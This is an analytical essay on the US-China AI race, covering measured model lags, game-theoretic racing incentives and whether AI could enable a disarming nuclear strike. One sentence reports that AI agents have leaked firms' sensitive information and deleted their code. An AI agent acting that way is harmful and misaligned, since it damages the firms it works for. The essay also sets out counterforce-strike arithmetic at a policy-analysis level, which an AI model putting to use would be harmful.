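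A stronger measure would make aggression impossible. The United States might build "active shields" (weapons that can fire only in response to an attack) or AI systems that refuse to help overpower another country. Nobody yet knows how to make AI refuse such requests reliably. Rivals would also need to check that the known systems worked as described and that there were no secret ones. Even if they confirmed both, an AI built for ordinary research might invent something that its owners could use as a weapon without its help.

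Some nearer-term measures are more familiar. The United States could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how its AI systems should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint and give Congress more control over first strikes. The details of these measures would matter. A bill that Congress considered in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, which could exclude an automated strike that involved no service members and ended in an afternoon.

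Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power, and easier if rivals doubt that such power is possible, that America will get it or that America would use it against them. The example of a steep decline with a cheap war supports this. There, attacking is worth 1.1 to the declining state and waiting is worth 1. If the rising state promised half of tomorrow's benefits, and the declining state thought there was a 25 percent chance that the promise would be kept, waiting would be worth 1.125, so even a rather unreliable promise would prevent the attack. But if the declining state valued living under the rising state at −1, the promise would need about a 47 percent chance of being kept to prevent the attack.

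### Whether any of this solves the commitment problem

None of the proposals gives a dominant state a reason to keep a promise that it would rather break. Resilience makes attack less attractive, and restraint makes the promise somewhat more believable. MAIM is meant to keep any state from becoming dominant, but it also depends on promises, because a government that stops its project has to trust that its rivals will stop theirs and will not sabotage it anyway.

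*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. In many repeated games, players cooperate because they expect to meet again and can punish cheating, and governments might learn to do the same. Fearon explains why this may fail when survival is at stake. Two gunslingers might both prefer to live in peace, but one who has been shot in the back cannot punish the other for it.

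Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic. They describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it could be sure that the other was doing the same. This is plausible if both governments fear losing control of superintelligence more than they want to own it. But a government confident that it could control the AI might prefer to go ahead even if it were sure that its rival was holding back.

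Fearon describes a more direct remedy, in which the rising state limits its new strength or shares it. In classical European diplomacy, a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too, which reduced their reason to attack. A leader in AI could in principle do the same by sharing chips or models with its rivals, but these would themselves be a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands near Leningrad, partly because Finnish leaders thought Stalin would use them to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid. American leaders would similarly worry that giving China enough chips to feel safe might also allow it to take the lead.

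## How large, lasting and visible a lead could be

American leaders who feared letting China catch up would first need to know how far behind it is. The usual measure, a comparison of the best American and Chinese AI models, leaves out other gaps that matter as much. Companies may have unreleased models that are better than their public ones. Turning a model into a working weapon takes time, and reorganising an army to use it takes longer. A country could be six months ahead in models and still be slower to give its soldiers useful AI tools.

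### The gap between the best models

A lag in months is the time since the leader first had a model as good as the follower's newest one. To measure it, researchers need a scale that fits models of different ages. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one index. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, runs its own tests and uses a method from educational testing to compare models that took different ones. The method estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. On the scale in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model that solved half of a set of tasks would then solve about 91 percent of them.

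Most recent figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because several leading Chinese developers release theirs this way. *How far behind are open models?* compares them with closed models on 17 benchmarks, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers only hacking ability.

| Models | Lag behind the leaders | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
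| Open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3, as of November 2026 | 6 to 7 months in hacking | Barry |
| Open-weight models, public tests | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open-weight models, private tests | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

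The choice of test explains some of these differences. Developers can train on published questions, deliberately or by accident, which makes their models look better than they are. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was two months behind, while CAISI found that it was eight months behind. Z.ai, the Beijing company that makes GLM-5.2, placed the model's coding ability between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 performed well below the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself.

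Easy tests also hide differences. On a set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. So although China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) called a gap of "around 3 percent" the lowest on record, such a gap could coexist with a lag of many months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also found that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed, but warned that AI was outpacing the tests.

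Even a good measurement of the lag is imprecise. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored slightly above a Google model from March and below an OpenAI model from April, which implies a lag of about eight months. Given the margin of error, the lag could have been anywhere from five months to ten or more. Irregular releases make the estimate less certain still. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that a follower's score usually falls between those of two of the leader's models, so comparing it with the weaker one overstates the lag and comparing it with the stronger one understates it. He prefers to fit smooth trend lines instead.

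One impressive release can mislead people about the size of a lead. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the leading American models in one ranking of website coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates of a 6-to-12-month lag. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than the most recent leading models. For 2026 as a whole, most of the evidence fits a Chinese lag of roughly four to eight months. The longer estimates deserve somewhat more weight because they tend to come from tests that developers could not prepare for.

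### Unreleased models and faster research

These comparisons mostly cover models that outsiders can use. If an American laboratory works with a model for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese laboratory releases its model at once, a measured lag of six months means a true lag of nine. If both wait three months, the measured lag is correct. Some unreleased models are important. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that theirs had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet.

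A private lead would matter most if the leading model sped up research on the next one, because rivals could not rent that model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of AI speeding up its own development have arguably begun, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents.

Google DeepMind was more cautious in October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of its production code, but the laboratory reported no significant speed-up in its own progress. Its internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate, except for one model that scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

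If those changes took as long as before and the other 12 percent took no time, programming would be only about 1.14 times as fast. The real gain is probably larger, since AI can shorten a task without doing all of it. But programming is only one part of AI research, and faster programming does not remove the wait for training runs.

But in an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI that helps to build its successors a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported. Both statements could be true if AI is contributing a great deal while further improvements become harder to find. Even so, a lead grows only if the leader's progress accelerates, and DeepMind's October figures show no acceleration.

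### From a better model to a stronger force

Suppose one state gets a powerful model seven months before its rival but needs 24 months to build a weapon around it and train people to use it. If the rival needs only 15 months to do the same, it will have the weapon in service two months before the first state.

How much this delay matters depends on the weapon. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* distinguishes a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that gets past all of an enemy's defences, from a slower shift in power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. A cyberattack needs little new equipment, so a lead of a few months might be long enough to use one. In the slower shift, how quickly armed forces adopt AGI could matter more than when it was invented.

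Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* argues that AGI will bring strategic surprise only if its applications are transparent and integrated into military capabilities. Requiring transparency makes sense for deterrence and compellence, because a government must know about a weapon to be swayed by it. The requirement seems odd for a surprise attack, which works better in secret.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* likewise does not expect AGI to turn automatically into dominance. It offers a framework for the mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, describes five related contests. States compete to:

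- invent AGI
- adopt AI throughout their economies
- dominate the global market for AI
- apply AI in their armed forces and intelligence services
- avoid a large-scale AI disaster

A state could develop AGI first and still lose influence if most other countries came to depend on its rival's cheaper models. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) believes that China releases open-weight models partly to create this dependence.

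Jackson adds that a country's advantage depends on the benefits of AI minus the harm from accidents and misuse. AI agents have already leaked firms' sensitive information and deleted their code. Suppose the first state to adopt AGI gains 10 units of benefit a year but loses 4 to such incidents, while a second state starts a year later, gains 9 and loses 1. The second state will catch up four years after the first adopted AGI, and then move ahead. An army that deployed AI hastily could lose its lead in the same way, although if war came in the first year, its rival would not yet have benefited from being cautious.

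### Copying, theft and chips

A follower can shorten its lag by distillation, which means asking a stronger model huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security, much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models in this way, and American firms also help supply the data that trains Chinese models. If this is right, part of China's position depends on continued access to those models and data. Distillation cannot copy a model that outsiders are unable to question, so the most secretive laboratory would lose the least of its lead this way.

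Stealing the leader's model weights would immediately close the gap between models. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model. With a tenth of the leader's chips, it could run about a tenth as many copies, which matters if the plan is to use millions of automated researchers or direct thousands of cyberattacks at once. Benchmarks compare models, so they do not measure how many copies each side can run.

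Chip supply is therefore the part of the lead that is hardest to copy, and CNAS (2026) warned in September that selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China would threaten a key American advantage. The effect of existing limits on chip sales is harder to judge. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported that China had gone from as much as five years behind to a few months behind while those limits were in force. The gap on Epoch AI's index has not exceeded 14 months since 2023, so China probably closed a smaller gap than DW reported. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) suggested that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might lengthen the lag to as much as nine months.

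### When racing pays

Whether a government tries to widen its lead depends on what it expects to gain by being first. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models this choice for two countries. Each can develop AI carefully or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss, c, which covers dangers such as losing control of the AI. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. A careful country facing an accelerating one has a smaller chance, x.

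Accelerating against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from ½ to 1 − x. It pays if

(½ − x)(A − B) > c.

If the rival is already accelerating, the cost will fall on both countries anyway, so accelerating is always the better reply.

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is ¼. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 20, before the cost. If the cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each will accelerate whatever the other does and both will end up with 50 instead of the 60 they would get from mutual caution. If the cost is 30, mutual caution can last, because a country that abandons it falls from 60 to 50. Mutual racing can also last, because a country that slows down alone falls from 30 to 10. In that case, the governments need to agree on caution before a race begins.

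Countries have less reason to race when their advances are easy to copy. If the second country could quickly imitate the first and get 70 instead of 20, a country that accelerated alone would gain only 7.5, less than the 10 it would give up to accelerate. A government that tightens security to protect its lead therefore also gives both sides more reason to race.

In a version with repeated rounds, AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability p. Meanwhile, each country earns C per round if both are careful, and a country that accelerates alone earns F. If each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives, mutual caution holds when

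((1 − p)/p) × [(½ − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F.

With the numbers above and a cost of 10, the part in square brackets equals 10. If there is a 90 percent chance that AGI will not arrive this round, careful development has to earn about 1.1 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50 percent, it has to earn 10 more. Caution becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems to get closer. It may be hard even at the start, because a company that releases better models sooner will often earn more.

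Abraham and colleagues also consider a strategy in which both countries are careful until one of them accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. If AGI is likely to be many rounds away, this can keep both countries careful, as long as each does better per round when both are careful than when both race. But each government has to be able to tell when the other has accelerated. The model assumes that both have the same information, but real governments do not.

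### Why both sides may think they are ahead

During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos, and inspectors could later check the numbers. Satellites can also photograph a data centre, but the photograph doesn't show what software it runs. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI "escapes easy counting" and that assessments of it are often wrong. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* adds that a proper comparison takes expertise in fields as different as chip manufacturing and power generation, and nobody is sure how much weight to give each factor. In one RAND exercise run by Predd and colleagues, participants playing American officials had to decide whether the claims behind a Chinese AI programme's timetable were true, and then heard an American company claim to have reached AGI.

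Today's best measurements depend on the rival's openness. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 thoroughly because it downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers, which it could not do with a secret military model. Benchmarks also do not measure fighting power. One of CAISI's hacking tests gives a model a flawed version of the engine inside the Chrome browser and the patch that fixes the flaw. An attacker trying to disable an air-defence network would have to find a flaw, get access to the network and avoid the people defending it.

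This uncertainty can cause a war even if neither side has a lead. Suppose two equally strong states dispute territory worth 100, and fighting would inflict losses worth 10 on each. If each believes its superior AI gives it a 65 percent chance of winning, each expects a war to be worth 55 and will not settle for less, but there is only 100 to share. If they knew the odds were even, each would expect a war to be worth 40, and many deals would be acceptable to both. In this example, bargaining fails once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 120 percent. If each side's losses were 40, the estimates would have to add up to more than 180 percent, so such a mistake is much more likely to start a war that both governments expect to keep limited.

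The two sides may be unable to correct the mistake by talking, for the reasons Fearon gave. Rendall and colleagues describe a worse possibility, in which one side enters a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces.

Exaggerating a rival's progress is also dangerous. In the earlier two-period example of preventive war, a state with a 60 percent chance of winning stays at peace if it expects those odds to last. If it wrongly believes they are about to fall to 5 percent, it attacks, even if its rival has made no progress. Merely suspecting such a decline can make a government more willing to strike first in a crisis.

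### Signs of a lead widening or closing

Several observations would help to show which way the lead is moving:

- **Lags on private tests.** If the same method gave six months, then nine, then twelve, that would be better evidence of a widening lead than any single release.
- **The effect of blocking distillation.** If Chinese models kept pace after losing access to American ones, they would have depended on copying less than the House committee thinks.
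- **Progress for a given amount of computing power.** Faster improvement without more chips would suggest that AI had begun to accelerate AI research. A steep fall in DeepMind's 88 percent would point the same way, though less clearly.
- **China's supply of advanced chips.** More imports or domestic production would let it run more copies of its models and more experiments.
- **Use by armed forces.** The useful figures are how long a new model takes to reach ordinary units, and how those units perform in exercises against opponents who are trying to defeat the AI.

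Outsiders can follow tests of AI models and, to some extent, chip sales, but they see much less of what happens inside laboratories and armies. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, American analysts would lose these tests as their clearest measure of China's progress, and they might not know whether China was hiding a breakthrough or a failure.

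## Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

To escape nuclear retaliation, a state with a large lead in AI would have to destroy nearly all of a rival's weapons before the rival could fire them, or intercept those it did fire. Strategists have studied disarming strikes since the 1950s, when the United States may briefly have been able to carry one out against the Soviet Union. AI could help an attacker find the rival's weapons, cut its leaders off from their forces, shoot down surviving missiles and make decisions faster.

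### How close to perfect an attack has to be

Suppose the defender has N launchers and the attacker has a probability q of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, N(1 − q) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is qᴺ.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
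| 100 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 600 | 99% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 600 | 99.9% | 0.6 | 55% |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher would probably miss at least one out of 100, and would almost certainly miss several out of 600. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying all 600, the attacker would have to reduce the chance of missing each launcher to about 1 in 5,700. A large arsenal is therefore hard to eliminate even if no single launcher is safe. In *Counterforce Revisited*, Fetter and Glaser (2005) similarly judged counterforce useless against forces like the Soviet Union's, but thought it might limit the damage from a small one.

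Attackers can raise q by aiming several warheads at each target. If one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo, three have a 99.2 percent chance, provided they fail independently. This uses up warheads quickly. Pimpale describes a 2006 study in which Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated that a surprise American attack on Russia would need 2,890 warheads to hit 799 aim points. The United States now has about 1,800 warheads deployed. More accurate missiles would reduce the number needed.

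The formula also assumes that failures are unrelated. As in the earlier example of air combat, they may have a common cause, such as a leak that prompts the defender to move all its launchers. If q is 99 percent and the attacks on all 100 launchers succeed or fail together, the average number of survivors is still one, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from the 37 percent in the table to 99 percent. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, all 100 launchers survive.

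Testing missiles one at a time would not show how likely such a failure is. To be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 percent, a government would need about 300 full rehearsals of the attack without a failure. It cannot hold even one, because the enemy's crews, sensors and commanders would have to take part. AI could make simulations much better, but a simulation cannot include a tunnel or backup radio link that the attacker has never discovered.

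How many surviving weapons an attacker could accept is a political question, though most leaders would presumably hesitate to lose even one city. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes optimists about deterrence, who think that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly because a small chance of retaliation is enough. Pimpale suggests that authoritarian governments, or states already at war, might be more willing to accept losses.

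### Finding missiles on land

States have mainly protected their missiles by hardening and concealing them. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press argued that accurate weapons were undermining hardening and better remote sensing was undermining concealment. The threat to hardened silos is decades old. According to Pimpale, a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos.

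AI matters more for mobile launchers than for fixed ones. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) compares tracking them to the way a car insurer identifies a driver. The insurer's phone app records how a customer accelerates, brakes and turns, which lets the company tell whether the parent or the teenager is driving. An intelligence agency could likewise learn a missile unit's habits by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and data from hacked phones. Bracken thinks AI, together with these other technologies, now makes it possible to track and destroy targets that used to survive by moving.

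In peacetime the attacker might not need to track launchers. Pimpale notes that Russia and China usually keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, whose locations are known. China also keeps most of its warheads separate from its missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025). Pimpale therefore considers a strike without a preceding crisis the most feasible kind. Such a strike would also be the hardest for a government to justify, since nobody would be threatening it at the time.

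Once the launchers leave their garrisons, they can keep moving after an attacker finds them. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can move 30 kilometres during the half-hour flight of an intercontinental missile, or 10 kilometres during the ten-minute flight of a missile fired from a nearby submarine. The attacker would have to keep watching the launcher and redirect the weapon in flight, or devastate a large area. A satellite in low orbit keeps any one place in view for only minutes, so continuous watch requires many satellites. Radar satellites can see through cloud and darkness but not into a tunnel.

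Other vehicles also make launchers harder to find. Suppose 100 launchers are driving among 100,000 similar-looking lorries, and software identifies each vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. It will miss one launcher and wrongly flag about 1,000 lorries. More images from different sensors would eliminate most of these mistakes, unless the defender had disguised the lorries as launchers. Russia and Ukraine have both used many decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute. Pimpale still expects satellites and AI to locate most dispersed launchers, though he accepts that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly.

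### Finding submarines

Missile submarines at sea are the hardest nuclear forces to find. Asia Times presents the optimistic case for the searcher, in which sensors may make the oceans as transparent by the 2030s as radar made the skies. Drone swarms would patrol near the coast, satellites would flag anomalies and seabed fibre-optic cables would serve as microphones. AI would combine these data to locate submarines in real time. Searching may also become cheaper. The Strategist, an Australian publication, compares a $1 billion American frigate with uncrewed ships that reportedly cost $20 million each.

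Pimpale reports a precedent from the 1980s, when the United States could detect and track almost all Soviet missile submarines. But those submarines were noisier than modern ones. Seawater also absorbs light and most radio waves, which limits what a satellite can detect. Sound travels much further, but layers of water with different temperatures and saltiness bend it, and a quiet submarine is hard to hear over the noise of waves, whales and cargo ships. AI can recognise a submarine's faint sound in a recording only if that sound reached the microphone.

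The most thorough recent assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI for detecting submarines. It found that AI could improve detection only by processing the sounds that passive sonar picks up, and that the improvement was incremental. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) also concludes that physics keeps the seas far from transparent "for now".

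Even after a submarine is detected, its known position soon goes out of date. Moving at 10 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within about 180,000 square kilometres a day later, roughly half the area of Germany. The attacker would therefore need to track every submarine continuously and be ready to strike them all at once.

It would be easier to wait outside a port or in a narrow passage and follow each submarine as it left. According to the Modern War Institute, Chinese analysts have suggested using large groups of underwater drones to trail American submarines through such passages. Horowitz (2026) told a US congressional commission that these drones could be a growing challenge to the US Navy, especially in narrower areas such as the Taiwan Strait. He thought China could easily take the lead in fielding new undersea capabilities over 10 to 15 years. The defender could respond with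 drones that imitate the sound of a missile submarine.

Longer-range missiles also help submarines stay hidden by letting them remain in waters that their own navy protects. In July 2026 China fired what was probably a JL-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometres. A missile with that range could reach Alaska and Hawaii from waters near China, but not the rest of the United States, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). The Pentagon estimates that China's submarines now carry the longer-range JL-3 instead.

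Sanchez's forecast covers several decades, so it could fail if AI greatly accelerates physics. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), by three writers with links to Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, suggests how this might happen. It includes detecting undersea vehicles among the problems for which researchers can easily check a proposed solution. A state could have AI agents try thousands of unlikely ideas and would need only one to work. This is a reason to be less confident about the 2040s, but the search can succeed only if submarines give off some detectable signal that nobody has yet learned to use.

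### Stopping the order to retaliate

An attacker might also prevent retaliation by keeping leaders from ordering it in time. Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. The defender's satellites and radars must detect the attack and report it to the leaders, who must then work out who is attacking, decide what to do and send the order. Crews must then launch the missiles and get them clear of the area. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and either Russia or China, so a long enough delay at any step would leave the defender's missiles still in their silos when the warheads arrive.

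Much of this delay is possible without AI. A missile from a submarine near the coast can reach even inland targets in about ten minutes, while Lieber and Press expected Russian leaders to need at least 15 to understand what was happening and respond. Pimpale thinks AI would help most with cyberattacks on warning and communication systems, because finding software flaws is the kind of work AI already does well.

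An attacker could rarely be sure that a cyberattack would work when needed. The defender might have replaced a compromised computer, or found the intrusion and left it in place as a trap. The Modern War Institute counts more than 250 separate systems in the American nuclear command network. This gives an intruder many places to break in, but it also means that an order can reach the forces by many routes. A defender who noticed someone probing the network might put its forces on alert, and the attacker would lose the surprise that the rest of the plan depended on.

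A delay also does little against forces that can wait. Submarines at sea do not have to fire within half an hour, and states prepare for the loss of their leaders. The Soviet Union, for example, built a system called Perimeter, which Russia reportedly still maintains. Pimpale says that, as far as is known, Perimeter allowed authority to pass to officers in a bunker if the leadership could not be reached, rather than launching everything by itself as popular accounts describe. He estimates that switching to a backup commander would probably take more than 30 minutes, which might be too late for missiles in silos but not for submarines.

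### Intercepting the survivors

Because some missiles would probably survive any first strike, Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the plan. Current defences are far too weak. According to him, the United States has 44 long-range interceptors, each with a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each incoming warhead, it could engage 11 warheads and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all. If each warhead came with three convincing decoys, the same interceptors could engage fewer than three real warheads.

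Interception and a first strike can compensate for each other's failures. Suppose a strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 600 launchers, each surviving launcher fires one warhead, and the defence has a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead. Each launcher then has a one in a thousand chance of getting a warhead through, and the chance that nothing gets through is 55 percent, compared with 0.2 percent without the defence. To raise it to 90 percent, the defence would have to stop about 98 percent of the warheads fired.

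Pimpale expects AI to make design and production so cheap that a superpower could afford thousands of ground-based interceptors and about 100,000 in space. So many are needed in space because satellites keep moving, and only a small share would be close enough to a launch site at any moment. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes. After that, the interceptor has to distinguish warheads from decoys, which is difficult because a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path outside the atmosphere. AI could improve this sorting, but the country launching the missiles can test its decoys against its own sensors and use the ones that work best.

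The United States is already pursuing much larger air and missile defences under the Golden Dome plan, which President Trump announced in January 2025. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) treats the plan as part of a wider turn towards deterrence and away from cooperation. A rival could respond by adding warheads to its missiles, attacking the system's satellites or using weapons that avoid missile defence, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russia is still developing.

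Putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit would take many launches, which other states would notice. Pimpale considers whether an attacker could disguise the weapons as something else, such as a space data centre, but he acknowledges that espionage could expose the plan. An open build-up would give the defender time to prepare, but the attacker might also win without fighting if the defender recognised that it could no longer retaliate and gave in.

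### The fear of a 90-second decision

Speed is the aspect of American AI that has attracted the most attention in China. On 23 November 2026, The New York Times published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies by Chris Buckley, its chief China correspondent. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Chinese military researchers worry that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that the United States could cut its nuclear decision-making time "from the traditional 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less".

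This figure refers to the time the United States would need to decide. Chinese leaders' time to respond would depend on the missiles' flight time and how soon China detected them. The general in charge of American nuclear forces told the Senate in March 2025 that AI would "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but he gave no such target.

Deciding in 90 seconds would make little difference to a planned surprise attack, because the attacker could take months to decide. Speed would matter more against mobile launchers. Suppose American sensors detect a launcher moving at 60 kilometres an hour, and a missile needs ten minutes to reach it. If the decision takes 15 minutes, the launcher can travel 25 kilometres before the missile arrives. If the decision takes 90 seconds, it can travel only 11.5 kilometres, and the area where it might be is nearly five times smaller. With a 30-minute flight,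 the area would only halve. Faster decisions therefore help most when the weapons are already close, and they would matter less if sensors could track the launcher continuously.

According to the review, China has about 620 warheads, and forecasters widely expect it to have around 1,000 by 2030. It has built some 320 silos in its northern deserts. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told the newspaper that Beijing thinks AI makes it much harder for its missiles to survive. Another analyst, Jacob Stokes, said the American lead in advanced chips added to the worry.

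The studies are good evidence that Chinese military researchers take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence of what Chinese leaders believe. Researchers may emphasise a threat to win attention or funding, and outsiders can misread their work. The New York Times earlier used Chinese military studies to suggest a major change in nuclear doctrine, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know about that New York Times Article* examined the sources and found little evidence for it. The new review's claim is more modest because it concerns only what researchers fear, and Chinese experts have long had similar fears about American missile defence and precision weapons.

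In a study this year, two Chinese military institutes also warned against adopting AI too hastily, according to an account of the review in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026). They said that in a crisis, algorithms could amplify false or misleading data and push commanders into disastrous decisions.

### Whether the attacker could stay ahead of the defender

A defender could counter each of these methods if it had enough time, but Pimpale thinks the attacker would adapt faster and estimates that it would need two to five years. Generous and colleagues provide some support for this view. The first of the new American Columbia-class missile submarines has been under construction since 2020 and should be finished in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade.

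This comparison somewhat favours the attacker, because Pimpale's schedule assumes that AI greatly accelerates the attacker's industrial work. The defender can also take some steps quickly, such as sending more submarines to sea and moving its launchers out of their garrisons. Generous and colleagues recommend preparing many different means of retaliation, including ones the United States has developed but never deployed, so that no single discovery could defeat them all. They think constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but would risk a destabilising arms race.

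Edward Geist argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI will favour deception. If he is right, that is another reason to expect deterrence to survive. Lonergan summarises his idea of a "fog of war machine" that makes a successful counterforce attack less certain. Such a machine could insert false images into a satellite feed or imitate the voice of someone in the chain of command. A defender with 100 launchers could ruin the attacker's plan by making the attacker doubt the position of just three.

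Geist's argument is strongest when the two sides have similar AI. If only one side has a very advanced system, it may recognize the other's false images and produce convincing ones of its own. The defender could still rely on physical concealment, since a tunnel blocks the view however capable the observer's AI is.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment asked in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 whether AI would end mutual assured destruction. They think it probably would not, and their later interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast is titled *AGI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*. They consider much the same methods as Pimpale, namely finding all of a rival's weapons, disabling its command network and improving missile defence. They agree with him about the stakes, saying that if AI did undermine deterrence, the AI's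 owner could be "unrivalled" in its ability to threaten and dominate others.

The case that a nuclear deterrent would survive is strong for Russia and the United States, which have large arsenals and submarines on patrol. It is weaker for China, mainly in peacetime, when many of its warheads are in storage and few of its submarines are at sea, though China is improving its position every year. North Korea has far fewer weapons, which suggests that a state like it could lose its deterrent well before a great power did. Pimpale may be right that no law of physics rules out a disarming strike on a great power, but he has to assume that surveillance, surprise and interception all succeed together, and the attacker could learn whether the combination worked only by starting a nuclear war.

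### How the fear alone could make war more likely

Uncertainty about whether a first strike would work may deter an attacker without reassuring the defender. The attacker needs to be almost certain of success, but the defender has reason to worry at much lower odds. If Chinese leaders thought an American first strike had a 30 percent chance of destroying all their missiles, they could still expect the United States not to try it, but few governments would be content to depend on that.

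American policy gives rivals some grounds for concern. Lieber and Press recommended that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal. A defender's simplest response is to build more weapons. If q, the chance of destroying each launcher, is 99 percent, increasing the number of launchers from 100 to 600 reduces the chance of losing them all from 37 to 0.2 percent. China's expansion is consistent with this response, although the Carnegie Endowment (2024) found experts divided over whether China is reacting to American defences and precision weapons or pursuing a more aggressive strategy. American planners cannot be sure either, and they cited the Chinese build-up when they questioned whether their own arsenal was large enough. France also announced in March 2026 that it would enlarge its arsenal.

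A defender can also adopt launch on warning. The United States allows for it but has historically preferred to wait for a nuclear explosion on its territory before retaliating, as a senior official confirmed in 1997. Russia's 2024 policy permits nuclear use once Russia has reliable information that a massive air and space attack is crossing its border. A Chinese military document allows a launch once China has confirmed that enemy missiles are on the way. China could not do this with missiles whose warheads were still in a depot, so moving more warheads onto missiles would be an early sign that it was relying on launch on warning.

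Launch on warning saves missiles from a real attack but makes a false alarm far more dangerous. Around 1980, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were approaching. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned the warning was false. In 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch after detecting sunlight on clouds.

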